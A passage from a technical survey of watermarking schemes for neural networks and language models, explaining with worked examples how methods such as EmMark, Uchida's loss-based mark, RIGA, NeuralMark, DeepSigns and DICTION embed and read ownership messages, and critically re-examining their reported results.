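The first term favours large weights, because a change of one is proportionally smaller for a 6 than for a 1. The second term depends on the weight's channel c, the group of weights that multiply the same input to the layer. A_c measures how large that input is in the original full-precision model, and max(A) and min(A) are the largest and smallest such values in the layer. Channels with large inputs matter most to the model's performance, so a thief who scrambles their weights to destroy the message also damages the model.

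Suppose that the values of A range from 0 to 10, and that α and β are both 0.5, as in the main experiments:

| Weight | Value of A for its channel | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.08 | 2.50 | 2.58 |

EmMark skips weights that are already at the top or bottom of the allowed range, presumably because another step could push them out of it. In each layer, it collects 50 or 60 times as many low-scoring candidates as it needs, then uses a secret random seed to pick the ones to mark.

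The two terms conflict because the owner's own edits also do more harm in an important channel. The harm appears to be small. On a four-bit version of OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, choosing weights by channel alone gave a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 14.65, compared with 14.61 using both terms.

To read the message, the owner recomputes the scores, uses the seed to find the marked positions and subtracts the original quantised weights from those in the suspect model. A weight that went from 5 to 6 gives +1. Without the original weights, the owner could not tell whether a 6 had been a 5 or a 7. The owner therefore has to store them, along with the full-precision activations, α, β, the seed and the message.

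Zhang and Koushanfar tested OPT and Llama 2 models with between 125 million and 70 billion weights. They put 300 bits in each eight-bit layer and 40 in each four-bit layer. On average, neither perplexity nor accuracy on four sets of test questions got worse. Choosing positions at random did almost as well in eight-bit models but not in four-bit ones:

| Four-bit model | Perplexity without a mark | With EmMark | With random positions |
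|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 14.61 | 14.61 | 27.88 |
| OPT-13B | 11.60 | 11.60 | 13.16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.94 | 4.94 | 4.95 |

Random placement nearly doubled the perplexity of OPT-2.7B, which is surprising because it changed only 7,680 of the model's 2.7 billion weights, spread across 192 quantised layers. One possible cause is overflow. If the random version doesn't skip weights at the top of the range, adding one may turn the largest positive value into the most negative one. In that case, much of EmMark's advantage would come from simply excluding those weights rather than from its score.

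Quality held up to about 100 bits per layer in this model, or 19,200 bits in total.

Zhang and Koushanfar also rely on the full-precision model staying private, so that outsiders can't recompute the scores. This wouldn't work for the models they tested, whose full-precision weights are public, although the seed would still hide the exact positions.

EmMark could embed a different message in each customer's copy, but Zhang and Koushanfar consider only one owner who checks for one mark. *LineageMark* (2026) describes this single-owner setting as the main target of recent white-box methods for language models. If customers had differently marked copies, two of them could compare files and find many of the marked weights, because the copies would differ only in those weights.

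### Building the mark on quantities that rewriting leaves unchanged

Fernandez and colleagues hide their message in the arbitrary part of the weights, where a thief can easily overwrite it. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, by researchers at Lenovo, bases its watermark on quantities that stay the same when someone reorders or rescales the weights.

The scheme uses the embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. For a token with row e, it multiplies the query and key from the first attention layer:

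a = (eW_Q)(eW_K)ᵀ

Suppose a thief reorders the columns of the embedding table with a permutation matrix π, multiplies the table by a constant c and inserts an invertible matrix B into the attention layer. To keep the model's outputs the same, he has to compensate in the attention weights:

e′ = c · eπ

W_Q′ = (1/c) · πᵀW_QB

W_K′ = (1/c) · πᵀW_K(B⁻¹)ᵀ

In the new product, c cancels with 1/c, π with πᵀ, and B with B⁻¹, so a has the same value as before.

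As printed, the algorithm's formula gives a single number for each token, but the next step needs a list as long as an embedding row. Multiplying one token's query by the keys of many different tokens would produce such a list, and the same cancellations would apply, but the paper doesn't state this explicitly. The owner computes t of these lists, which form the rows of a matrix A.

She then picks 50 other tokens at random and shuffles the numbers in each of their embedding rows with a secret permutation. She keeps most of the numbers in each row and solves for the last t, so that

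A · Mᵀ = 0

where M contains the marked rows. In other words, multiplying any marked row by any row of A, number by number, and adding the results gives zero.

For example, let t be 1, let A be (5, 4, 0.5), and let a marked row start with 0.3 and 0.2. The last number x has to satisfy 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.5x = 0, which gives x = −4.6. A value this large would stand out, so the owner divides it by a secret factor, say 20, and stores −0.23. When she reads the mark, she multiplies the stored value by 20. The Lenovo researchers chose a factor of 1,000. They also shuffle the numbers in A until the equations no longer have extreme solutions.

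After fine-tuning or compression, the sums will no longer be exactly zero, so the verifier checks whether they are unusually close to it. For each marked row, she repeats the calculation with many random permutations in place of the secret one. The row might pass if its sum is among the 20% closest to zero, and the owner might claim the model if at least 30 of the 50 rows pass. With the wrong key, about ten rows should pass by chance. With 100,000 customers, the probability that at least one wrong customer's key reaches 30 is about 0.007%.

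The scheme thus identifies a customer's key and doesn't spell out a message. Telling 100,000 customers apart is equivalent to about 17 bits.

Although a is invariant, the marked rows change if a thief reorders the columns of the embedding table, because the marked numbers move with the columns. The verifier first has to restore the order by matching each column to the most similar one in the original table. The owner therefore has to store that table, along with the secret permutations, the selected tokens and the scaling factor. Uniform rescaling is less of a problem, because a sum of zero multiplied by a constant is still zero.

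In a version for multiple customers, the owner adds noise to the unmarked rows as well, so that comparing two copies doesn't immediately reveal the marked ones. She applies a secret orthogonal transform to these rows, sets some of the resulting values to plus or minus one standard deviation, and then reverses the transform.

The researchers tested both versions on ten benchmarks, with t between 5 and 20. The averages below were recalculated from the individual task scores because some of the printed averages for the multi-user version don't match those scores.

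| Model | No mark | Single-user mark | Multi-user mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.6 to 66.1 |
| Phi3-4B | 72.2 | 73.7 | 73.3 to 73.9 |
| Gemma-2B | 32.9 | 32.9 | 31.7 to 36.8 |

The single-user mark changes at most 1,000 weights, 20 in each of 50 rows, so it makes sense that Llama's and Gemma's scores hardly change. Phi3's 1.5-point gain is harder to explain, because such a small edit shouldn't make a model better. The researchers may have tested the unmarked model under slightly different conditions.

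The noise in the multi-user version clearly affects Gemma. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, its score rose from 0.96 to 28.85 in one setting. Each question has only two possible answers, so a score below 1 suggests that the unmarked model mostly failed to answer in the expected format. The noise may have changed the format of the model's answers more than its ability, so the Llama results are better evidence that the mark does little harm.

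### Spreading a timestamp over one layer

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) consider intruders who break into a data centre and smuggle a model's weights out over the network. They propose marking the copy on each server with the time and its location, so that a stolen file would show when and where it was taken. The owner would have to renew the mark repeatedly, which is practical only if embedding is very fast.

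The message has 128 bits. The owner pads it with zeros and applies an error-correcting code with 64 check bits, which can repair about seven errors. More zeros bring the total to 640 bits. She then selects R weights at random from one layer and changes each of them by

Δw_r = γ · Σ_k b_k S_kr, with γ = 6σ/√R

Here b_k is the k-th bit, coded as +1 or −1, σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, and S is a secret table of random +1s and −1s with one row per bit and one column per selected weight. Every selected weight therefore carries a small part of each of the 640 bits.

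If the two bits are +1 and −1 and the rows of S are (+1, +1, −1, −1) and (+1, −1, +1, −1), the four weights change by 0, 2γ, −2γ and 0. To read the first bit, the verifier multiplies each change by the matching entry in the first row and adds the products, which gives 4γ. The second row gives −4γ, so the signs of the two sums match the bits.

In practice, the verifier multiplies the suspect model's weights by S without first subtracting the original weights. The original weights are unrelated to the random signs, so they mostly cancel, leaving a remainder of around σ√R. The mark contributes γR, or 6σ√R. Each bit is therefore about six times as strong as the remainder, as long as R is much larger than 640 and the bits don't interfere too much.

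The amplitude γ applies to a single bit. With 640 bits added to the same weights, a selected weight typically changes by about 25γ, or 152σ/√R. That would be 15% of a standard deviation if R, the number of selected weights, were a million, and 48% if it were 100,000. Brown and colleagues don't give the value of R.

Before adding the changes, they adjust them so that fine-tuning should disturb the mark less. They run the model once on 2,048 tokens of ordinary text and compute the gradient g, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each selected weight. They then remove the part of the mark that points along g:

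Δw ← Δw − (gᵀΔw / ‖g‖²) · g

If g is (3, 4) and the planned change is (2, 1), the adjusted change is (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with g is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so a training step along g does not change the mark's strength along its own direction, and the mark has almost no effect on the loss for that text.

Making the change perpendicular to the gradient g probably contributes little. A random change to a million weights is already almost perpendicular to any given gradient, and on average only about a millionth of its squared length lies along g. Fine-tuning also follows many different gradients, computed on other data. Brown and colleagues recovered the full message after a short fine-tuning run, but they don't compare results with and without the adjustment. Spreading each bit over many weights and correcting errors may account for most of the success.

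Embedding takes 0.1 seconds on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, if the weights and text are already in memory. Brown and colleagues tested it on a single feed-forward table in a model they don't name. They did not test deliberate attempts at removal, and they don't report how much quality is lost. A large loss seems unlikely, because the total squared change is about 23,000σ² whatever the value of R. In a layer of ten million weights, this is roughly 0.2% of the total squared size of the weights.

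GaussMark also adds random noise to the weights, but *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) notes that GaussMark detects the noise from likelihood gradients, which measure how the probability of a text changes with each weight. For the forensic mark, the owner needs to store only the selected positions and the table S, or a random seed that regenerates both, so an outside verifier could read the message without seeing the unmarked model.

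## Training the message into the weights

Training-time schemes add the message to the training loss instead of editing finished weights. Uchida and colleagues published the simplest one in 2017. Most later schemes that read a message from trained weights keep its basic design and change one part.

### A second term in the loss

Uchida and colleagues mark one convolutional layer of an image classifier. They avoid the fully connected layers near the output because people often discard those when they adapt a network to a new task. In the main experiment, the marked layer has 64 filters, and each filter holds a 3 × 3 block of weights for each of 64 input channels. Each filter therefore has 576 weights, and the layer has 36,864.

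Reordering the filters, like reordering neurons, can leave the network's output unchanged. The owner therefore averages them, position by position:

w_i = (1/L) · Σ_l W_il

Here L is the number of filters and W_il is the weight at position i in filter l. The 576 averages form a list w that does not depend on the order of the filters.

The secret key is a matrix X with one row for each message bit and one column for each average. To read bit j, the verifier computes the projection

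p_j = Σ_i X_ji w_i

and reads a 1 if p_j is zero or more, and a 0 otherwise.

Training needs a smoother rule, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every bit as it was and so gives no hint about which way to go. Uchida and colleagues use the sigmoid function, σ(p) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵖ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 at p = 0. With y_j = σ(p_j), the watermark loss is the binary cross-entropy

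E_R = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)]

If the wanted bit b_j is 1, only −log y_j remains, which is close to zero when y_j is close to 1 and grows without limit as y_j approaches 0. The network trains on the total loss E₀ + λE_R, where E₀ is the task loss and λ is 0.01.

Differentiating the watermark loss gives a simple expression:

∂E_R/∂w = Σ_j (y_j − b_j) X_j

A training step moves w along each row X_j of the matrix in proportion to how far that row's bit is from its target.

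This worked example uses w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.3), a message of two 1s and a learning rate of 0.5, and leaves out the task loss.

| | First bit | Second bit |
|---|---|---|
| Row of X | (1, −1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1, −1) |
| Projection before the step | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| y before the step | 0.611 | 0.426 |
| y − b | −0.389 | −0.574 |
| Projection after the step | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The gradient is −0.389 · (1, −1, 0.5) − 0.574 · (0.5, 1, −1), or (−0.677, −0.185, 0.380). Subtracting half of it from w gives (0.538, −0.007, 0.110). The second bit read 0 before the step, and now both bits read 1.

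In real training, each step pushes the weights much less. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and λ is 0.01, so the multiplier starts at 0.001 instead of 0.5, and each weight gets only 1/64 of the push on its average. But the network takes about 156,000 steps over 200 epochs, which leaves plenty of time for the message to form while the network learns its task.

Training also keeps pushing each projection away from the threshold after its bit is correct, because the cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. The watermark loss was 0.000476 at the end of training. This must be an average per bit, since the same measure was only about 1.07 for an unmarked network with more than half of its bits wrong. If all the bits were equally strong, each projection would be about 7.6, far from the threshold at zero.

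### Choosing the secret matrix

Uchida and colleagues compared three kinds of matrix. In a direct matrix, each row has a single 1 and is otherwise zero, so a bit is the sign of one average. In a difference matrix, each row has one 1 and one −1, so a bit depends on which of two averages is larger. In a random matrix, every entry is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so every average contributes to every bit.

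They embedded 256 bits with each matrix while training a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. All 256 bits were correct in every case.

| Matrix | Test error | Remaining watermark loss |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 8.04% | – |
| Direct | 8.21% | 0.124 |
| Difference | 8.37% | 0.062 |
| Random | 7.97% | 0.000476 |

The test errors are weak evidence for preferring one matrix to another. On the 10,000 test images, the network marked with the random matrix misclassifies seven fewer than the unmarked network, and the network marked with the difference matrix misclassifies 33 more. Training the same network twice could easily produce gaps of that size.

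The matrices differ much more clearly in watermark loss. With a direct matrix, a strong 1 requires a large average, so the 64 weights behind it have to rise together. Many weights in the marked layer ended up near 2, which agrees with the loss of 0.124, since that corresponds to an average of about 2.0. Anyone who drew a histogram of the layer's weights would notice the peak near 2.

A random row spreads the change across all 576 averages. Shifting each by about 0.004 in the right direction is enough to raise one projection by 2. The actual shifts are larger because 256 rows affect the same averages, but the histogram still looked much like that of an unmarked network. Uchida and colleagues used random matrices in the rest of their experiments, and most later schemes have done the same.

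The test message was all ones. With a random matrix this makes no difference, because embedding a 0 instead of a 1 is the same as flipping the signs in that row, and the flipped row is just as random. With a direct matrix, a mixed message would presumably produce a second peak near −2.

### New networks, trained networks and missing labels

The same loss term also works on a network that has already been trained. Uchida and colleagues took networks trained without a watermark and trained them again on CIFAR-10, with and without the term.

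| Starting point | Test error without a mark | Test error with a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 8.04% | 7.97% |
| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | 7.66% | 7.70% |
| Network trained on Caltech-101, photographs of objects in 101 categories | 7.93% | 7.94% |
| Network trained on CIFAR-10, with its own predictions as labels | 7.86% | 7.75% |

The mark did not measurably reduce performance on this task. The largest gap was 0.11 percentage points, in favour of the marked network, and the remaining watermark loss was about 0.0005 in all four cases.

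The last row uses distillation, in which a network learns from a trained network's predictions instead of the true labels. Uchida and colleagues intended this for a platform that embeds watermarks for copyright holders but has no access to their labels, though the platform would still need suitable images.

However, the "fine-tuning" here was more than a light adjustment. The second training run restarted at a learning rate of 0.1, 125 times the first run's final rate, and lasted as long as the first. Shorter runs might be enough, but these experiments don't test that. Uchida and colleagues also tried changing the finished weights directly, which did much more harm to accuracy.

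### How many bits fit

Uchida and colleagues advise owners to embed fewer bits than there are averages, because otherwise the problem is overdetermined. But each bit fixes only the sign of its projection, which is a much weaker constraint than fixing its value. The advice would be right if each projection had to equal a particular number, since 1,024 equations in 576 unknowns generally have no solution.

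Later experiments used messages much longer than advised. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the original paper, reported no errors for 1,024 bits in 576 averages. The survey by Li and colleagues lists error-free messages of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 bits in layers with 576, 1,152 and 2,304 averages. They credit the random matrix, but that alone doesn't explain why errors appear where they do.

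A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 does explain it. Cover worked out how often M adjustable weights can satisfy T random sign conditions at the same time. The probability is

P = (1/2^(T−1)) · Σ_{k=0}^{M−1} C(T−1, k)

where C(T−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from T−1. This equals the chance of getting fewer than M heads in T−1 tosses of a fair coin. When T is exactly 2M, the probability is one half.

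In the smallest case, there is one weight and the message is two 1s. The two random multipliers have the same sign with probability one half, and then a weight of that sign makes both products positive. If they have opposite signs, no weight does.

In large layers, the probability falls from almost 1 to almost 0 in a narrow range around 2M, so the limit for 576 averages is about 1,152 bits. The last column below applies Cover's formula to the tested layers. The error rates for 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800 bits come from *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, and the others from Li and colleagues' survey.

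| Averages | Message bits | Bits read wrongly | Chance that any solution exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1,024 | 0% | over 99.99% |
| 576 | 1,200 | 15.67% | 8% |
| 576 | 2,048 | 28.34% | practically 0 |
| 1,152 | 2,048 | 0% | over 99.99% |
| 1,152 | 2,400 | 12.46% | 2.5% |
| 2,304 | 4,096 | 0% | over 99.99% |
| 2,304 | 4,800 | 11.88% | 0.3% |

Training may fail to find suitable weights even when the formula shows that they exist, particularly because the same weights also have to perform the task. In the dither modulation experiments, the original sigmoid left 7.32% of 1,024 bits wrong in a layer with 576 averages, although Nagai and colleagues had reached zero errors with the same numbers of bits and averages. The dither modulation experiments started with a lower learning rate, 0.01 instead of 0.1, which may explain the difference. A sigmoid ten times as steep removed these errors, but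 it left about 13% of the bits wrong in two other networks, ResNet-50 with 1,000 bits and ResNet-34 with 1,024, where the marked layers also had 576 averages.

Longer messages are also embedded more weakly. In the layer with 576 averages, increasing the message from 256 to 1,024 bits raised the remaining watermark loss from 0.0005 to 0.067, so the projections lay much closer to the threshold. Uchida and colleagues' advice is still a sensible safety margin, although their reason for it is wrong.

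A watermark of thousands of bits has room for error correction and protection against collusion as well as a customer number, which takes only four bits for ten licensees. If several customers combine their copies, the marks mix and may no longer identify anyone. Li and colleagues describe DeepMarks, which uses the 2017 scheme to embed codes that can still identify the colluders. Codes of v bits serve (v² − v)/(k² − k) customers, where k is a second parameter of the code. With v = 7 and k = 3, seven bits serve seven customers, whereas simple numbering would need three.

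### A threshold that repeats

With a single threshold at zero, a projection of −8 has to rise by 8 to encode a 1. *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* reduces the required change by using the two interleaved grids of quantisation index modulation. It applies the grids to each projection instead of to individual weights, so every bit is still spread over the whole list of averages.

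The usual reading rule, which looks for the nearest grid point, jumps abruptly from 0 to 1, so training can't follow it. The scheme replaces it with a smooth wave:

θ(p) = σ(α · sin(βp))

The bit is 1 where the sine is positive and 0 where it is negative. A larger β makes the bands of 0s and 1s narrower, and a larger α makes the edges between them sharper. The rest of the loss is the same as before, with θ in place of the sigmoid.

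The experiments set both α and β to 10, which makes each band 0.314 wide. Under this rule, the projections in the worked example, 0.45 and −0.30, would both decode to 0. The nearest bands for 1 begin at 0.314 and −0.314, so the first projection must move by 0.14 and the second by less than 0.02 to encode a 1. Every projection is within 0.157 of a band for the bit the owner wants.

The researchers compared the wave with a single threshold, using the steeper sigmoid for the threshold to make the comparison fairer. They again used a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Its test error without a watermark was 8.73%.

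| Averages | Message bits | Repeating threshold: test error | Repeating threshold: wrong bits | Single threshold: test error | Single threshold: wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 256 | 8.20% | 0% | 8.15% | 0% |
| 576 | 1,024 | 7.63% | 0% | 8.90% | 0% |
| 576 | 1,200 | 7.96% | 0% | 8.05% | 15.67% |
| 2,304 | 4,096 | 7.64% | 0% | 8.60% | 0% |
| Three layers, 4,032 in all | 7,168 | 8.31% | 0% | 9.97% | 0% |
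| Three layers, 4,032 in all | 8,400 | 8.19% | 0% | 9.75% | 13.10% |

The wave does not help with short messages. For the longest messages that both methods read back without errors, it lowers the test error by 0.96 to 1.66 percentage points. It also fits more bits. With 1,200 bits in the smallest layer, however, the test errors are almost the same.

Some of that advantage may come from tuning. The researchers chose β by comparing test errors for 1,024 bits in the smallest layer, where the lowest error they found was 7.63%. With β at 15, the error was 9.68%, worse than with a single threshold. With β at 30, nearly half the bits were wrong. The three-layer results are more convincing, because the gap is larger and the researchers didn't use them to choose β.

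Cover's limit doesn't apply to a wave, because a projection that keeps growing passes through one band after another. In theory, even a single weight with unlimited range and precision could match a great many bits. Training makes more errors as the message gets longer, however. Li and colleagues' survey reports 5% of bits wrong when 2,048 bits are embedded in 576 averages, and 15.08% wrong for 2,400 bits.

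The drawback is a small margin for error. A projection in the middle of its band is only 0.157 from the nearest edge, whereas projections in the original 256-bit experiment were typically about 7.6 from zero. Random shifts of about 0.0065 in every average would move a typical projection by 0.157. The earlier mark could withstand shifts nearly 50 times as large. Even so, ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 left every bit intact in the researchers' tests.

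### A neural network in place of the matrix

Wang and Kerschbaum (2019) argue in *RIGA* that, even with a random matrix, the watermark term changes the distribution of the weights enough for an outsider to detect. They also consider a linear projection too easy to overwrite, because a randomly generated second matrix is likely to resemble the owner's in some bit positions. RIGA addresses both problems by adding two small neural networks, each with three fully connected layers.

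The first one, the extractor, replaces the matrix X. It takes the weights of the marked layer, or the averages of its filters, as input and outputs the message. The owner trains it together with the network she wants to mark and keeps it as her secret key.

An extractor that trains only on the marked network may learn to output the owner's message for any input. To prevent this, Wang and Kerschbaum first train 500 unmarked networks for the same task and assign each a random message. The extractor minimises

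d(m, F(w)) + d(m_r, F(w_u))

where F is the extractor, m is the owner's message, w holds the marked weights, w_u holds the weights of an unmarked network, m_r is that network's random message, and d measures the difference between two messages. The extractor thus has to base its output on the weights.

The second added network, the detector, is trained to distinguish marked weights from unmarked ones, much as one network in a generative adversarial network is trained to distinguish the other's fake images from real ones. The detector receives the weights in sorted order, since the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. It can therefore detect an unusual distribution of values, but not whether particular values are in unusual positions.

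After collecting the unmarked weights, the owner repeats three updates in turn:

1. She trains the detector to distinguish the current marked weights from the unmarked ones.
2. She trains the extractor to output her message for the marked weights and the random messages for the others.
3. She trains the marked network on E₀ + 0.01 · E_wm + 0.1 · E_det.

E_wm is the difference between the extracted message and the owner's. E_det is large when the detector classifies the weights as marked, so minimising it pushes the weights toward the distribution of unmarked weights. The detector can be used with other schemes because it doesn't depend on how the owner extracts the message.

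Wang and Kerschbaum tested RIGA on a fully connected layer, a convolutional layer and a layer of a recurrent network, which processes sequences. They trained more than 1,000 networks from different random starting points to measure how much accuracy normally varies, and found that the watermark did not reduce accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a single training run, where random variation can hide a small effect or be mistaken for one. One of the three networks became slightly more accurate, which they attribute to the extra loss terms, since these may stop the network from fitting its training data too closely.

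Wang and Kerschbaum embedded either 256 random bits or a colour logo of 128 × 128 pixels. The logo has 49,152 values, far more than anyone had embedded with a matrix. They attribute the larger capacity to training the extractor as well as the marked weights.

But much of the logo may therefore be stored in the extractor. The marked weights only have to be distinguishable from those of the 500 unmarked networks, and the extractor could supply the rest of the picture from its own weights. This may not matter to an owner who wants to display her logo in a dispute, but an owner who wants to tell customers apart needs to know how many different messages a single extractor can read from differently marked copies, which the logo experiment doesn't measure.

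RIGA also requires the owner to have hundreds of unmarked networks before she can mark one. Bellafqira and Coatrieux add that getting all three networks to converge together can be difficult when the marked one is very deep.

### Choosing which weights carry the message

Other schemes keep a simple reading rule and focus on which weights to use. *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks with Greedy Residuals* (Liu, Weng and Zhu, 2021) selects a few weights that are important to the network's performance and embeds the message in what it calls their residuals. Using few weights limits damage to the network, and using important ones makes later changes to the model less likely to destroy the message. EmMark uses a similar idea when it gives priority to channels with large inputs.

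Verification in the scheme of Liu and colleagues needs only the network itself, with no secret matrix or other outside data. This prevents one kind of forgery possible with the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, where someone who has the network can choose any message and train a matrix that "extracts" it without changing the weights. But because the reading rule has no secret key, anyone who knows the method can presumably tell where to look for the message.

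*Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, from 2025, keeps the secret matrix and ties the message to it. Yao and colleagues call their scheme NeuralMark. It works as follows:

1. The owner generates a random secret matrix K.
2. She puts K through SHAKE-256, a standard hash function, and uses the output as her message b, normally 256 bits long. She can add text such as her name to the input.
3. She lists the weights of the chosen layer, writes b over the list again and again, and keeps only the weights that fall under a 1.
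4. She repeats the filtering on the remaining weights, four times in all for image classifiers.
5. She averages neighbouring weights in what is left, multiplies the averages by K and applies the sigmoid.
6. The network trains on the task loss plus the binary cross-entropy between the result and b.

The last two steps are essentially the 2017 scheme, with λ set to 1.

The filter separates the owner from an attacker who uses the same method. For example, suppose a layer has 16 weights, the owner's hash is 1010 and the attacker's is 0110.

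| | Owner keeps | Attacker keeps | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 15 | 3, 7, 11, 15 |
| After two rounds | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 3, 6, 11, 14 | none |

With longer, unrelated hashes, each party keeps about one weight in 16 after four rounds. The attacker's selection then includes only about one in 16 of the owner's weights by chance, so a second message is mostly written to other weights. However, an attacker could skip the filter and write to every weight in the layer, including all of the owner's.

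The hash also makes forgery harder. A verifier accepts the message only if it is the hash of the matrix, so a forger can't pick a message and then adjust the matrix to fit, because any change to the matrix produces an entirely different hash. The same rule prevents the owner from writing a readable name directly into the weights. If she hashes her name along with the matrix, a verifier can confirm the name only by recomputing the hash from both.

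Yao and colleagues trained two image classifiers on five collections of photographs with each of several schemes, including those of Uchida and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues. They read back every message without error. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the five collections, calculated from the individual results.

| Scheme | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 62.81% | 69.48% |
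| Uchida and colleagues | 63.04% | 69.38% |
| Liu and colleagues | 63.07% | 69.30% |
| NeuralMark | 62.95% | 69.25% |

With all three schemes, the marked networks are more accurate than the unmarked AlexNet and less accurate than the unmarked ResNet-18, by less than 0.3 percentage points. These results give no reason to prefer one scheme over the others for accuracy.

A fourth scheme in the comparison, from 2024, adds random noise to the marked weights and takes a majority vote over several readings. It did about as well, with 63.04% and 69.52%.

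NeuralMark has the broadest tests, covering 13 network designs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point for nearly every design. The largest loss was 1.26 points, for WideResNet-50. That network reached only 59.67% without a mark, compared with 77.06% for the smaller ResNet-34, so it may not have been well trained.

Longer messages did not noticeably reduce accuracy either. Yao and colleagues embedded messages of 64 to 2,048 bits in ResNet-18 and recovered every bit. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 ranged from 75.84%, for the shortest message, to 76.51%, compared with 76.23% for the unmarked network.

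The evidence for language models is thinner. Yao and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a single text generation task. The smaller model performed as well with the watermark as without it. The larger, GPT-2 Medium, did slightly worse on all five quality measures. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference texts, fell from 68.70 to 67.73. The five measures score the same texts, so their agreement doesn't amount to five separate pieces of evidence.

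## Training the message into the activations

An attacker can search for a message in the weights by studying the file, because the message is stored there. A message in the activations appears only when someone runs the network on the secret inputs, so an attacker can't locate or read it from the file alone.

Designers also have reason to use activations because a message carried there should be hard for a thief to remove without harming the network. Many settings of the weights perform a task about equally well, but each layer still has to pass useful activations to the next. This argument is weaker when the secret inputs are unlike the network's ordinary inputs, because the thief only has to preserve roughly how the network responds to ordinary ones.

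Training the message into the activations also changes more of the network. In Uchida and colleagues' scheme, the watermark loss acts on the weights of a single layer. A layer's activations depend on every earlier layer as well, so a loss on the activations changes the weights in all of them.

### Moving the average activation of a class

DeepSigns, which Darvish Rouhani and colleagues proposed in 2018, reads its message from an average over many images of the same class. Bellafqira and Coatrieux describe how it marks a trained image classifier:

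1. The owner runs all the training images through the network and records the activations of one layer.
2. She fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the activations as a set of overlapping clusters, each with a mean and a spread. She uses as many clusters as there are classes.
3. She secretly chooses some of the clusters and computes their means.
4. She secretly picks training images from those clusters as trigger inputs.
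5. She fine-tunes the network until the mean activations of the trigger inputs, multiplied by a secret random matrix, give the message bits.

The fine-tuning minimises

E = E₀ + λ₁ · E_wat − λ₂ · E_sep

Here E₀ is the task loss and E_wat measures how far the projected means are from the intended bits. E_sep keeps the chosen means away from the others. Without it, training could push one class's cluster into another's, and the later layers might then confuse the two classes.

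Suppose the layer has three units, the chosen class is "cat", and the message is two 1s:

| | Mean activations for the cat triggers | First bit, matrix row (1, −2, 0.5) | Second bit, matrix row (−1, 0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (0.9, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.55, read as 1 | −0.25, read as 0 |
| After fine-tuning | (0.8, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.40, read as 1 | 0.20, read as 1 |

To read the message, the verifier runs the trigger images through the suspect network, averages the activations for each class, multiplies by the matrix and checks the signs. Averaging makes the reading steadier. In Bellafqira and Coatrieux's tests, 1% of the training images served as triggers, or about 600 for MNIST. If these are split evenly between two classes, each average covers 300 images and varies about a seventeenth as much as a single image's activations.

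In their 2022 preprint, Bellafqira and Coatrieux object that fine-tuning changes the activations, so the clusters in the updated network may differ from the original ones. This is mainly a problem during embedding, when the means used in E_sep could become outdated. The verifier doesn't repeat the clustering, because she already knows which images to use and which class each belongs to.

Their other objection is that DeepSigns holds few bits. In their tests it carried 128 bits in each of two class means. Cover's theorem should apply here too, with the layer's units in place of the weight averages, so the limit for each class is about twice the number of units. The marked layer of LeNet, one of the networks tested, has only 64 units, which puts 128 bits at the limit. Training still embedded every bit correctly, but solutions are scarce at the limit and the projections have to lie close to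 the threshold. This may be why later fine-tuning flipped about a third of LeNet's bits but at most 16% in the other three networks.

### Noise images and a learned projection

DICTION follows the same plan, but its trigger inputs are images of random noise, and a small neural network replaces the secret matrix. Bellafqira and Coatrieux argue that training images are poor triggers because the network may start to misclassify them, and that a matrix is too limited for long messages.

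The owner begins with two copies of her trained network. The original copy never changes, and the other will carry the mark. She then repeats four steps:

1. She generates noise images the size of the training images, drawing every pixel from a normal distribution.
2. She runs them through both copies and records the activations of the chosen layer.
3. She trains the projection network to output her message for the marked copy's activations and random bits for the original's.
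4. She trains the marked copy to perform its task and to produce activations that the projection network turns into her message.

She stops when every bit is correct and the marked copy is still accurate.

Let a′ be the marked copy's activations for a noise image, a the original's, P the projection network, b the message and r the random bits. The watermark loss is

E_wat = δ(P(a′), b) + δ(P(a), r)

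where δ is the cross-entropy for a message of bits, and the total loss is E₀ + λE_wat. The two networks take turns. The projection network minimises

λ · [δ(P(a′), b) + δ(P(a), r)]

and the marked copy minimises

E₀ + λ · δ(P(a′), b)

The random bits appear only in the first of these because the original copy's activations don't depend on the marked copy's weights. The random bits serve the same purpose as the random messages in RIGA, which prevent the extractor from simply giving the owner's message whatever input it receives.

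Bellafqira and Coatrieux compare this to a generative adversarial network (GAN), with the marked copy as the generator and the projection network as the discriminator. The comparison is loose, because a GAN's generator is trained to make its output indistinguishable from real data, whereas in DICTION both networks minimise the same term, δ(P(a′), b), so the marked copy helps the projection network tell the two copies apart. Nothing in the loss pushes the marked activations to look like the original ones.

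To read the message, the verifier generates noise images, runs them through the suspect network and averages the projection network's outputs:

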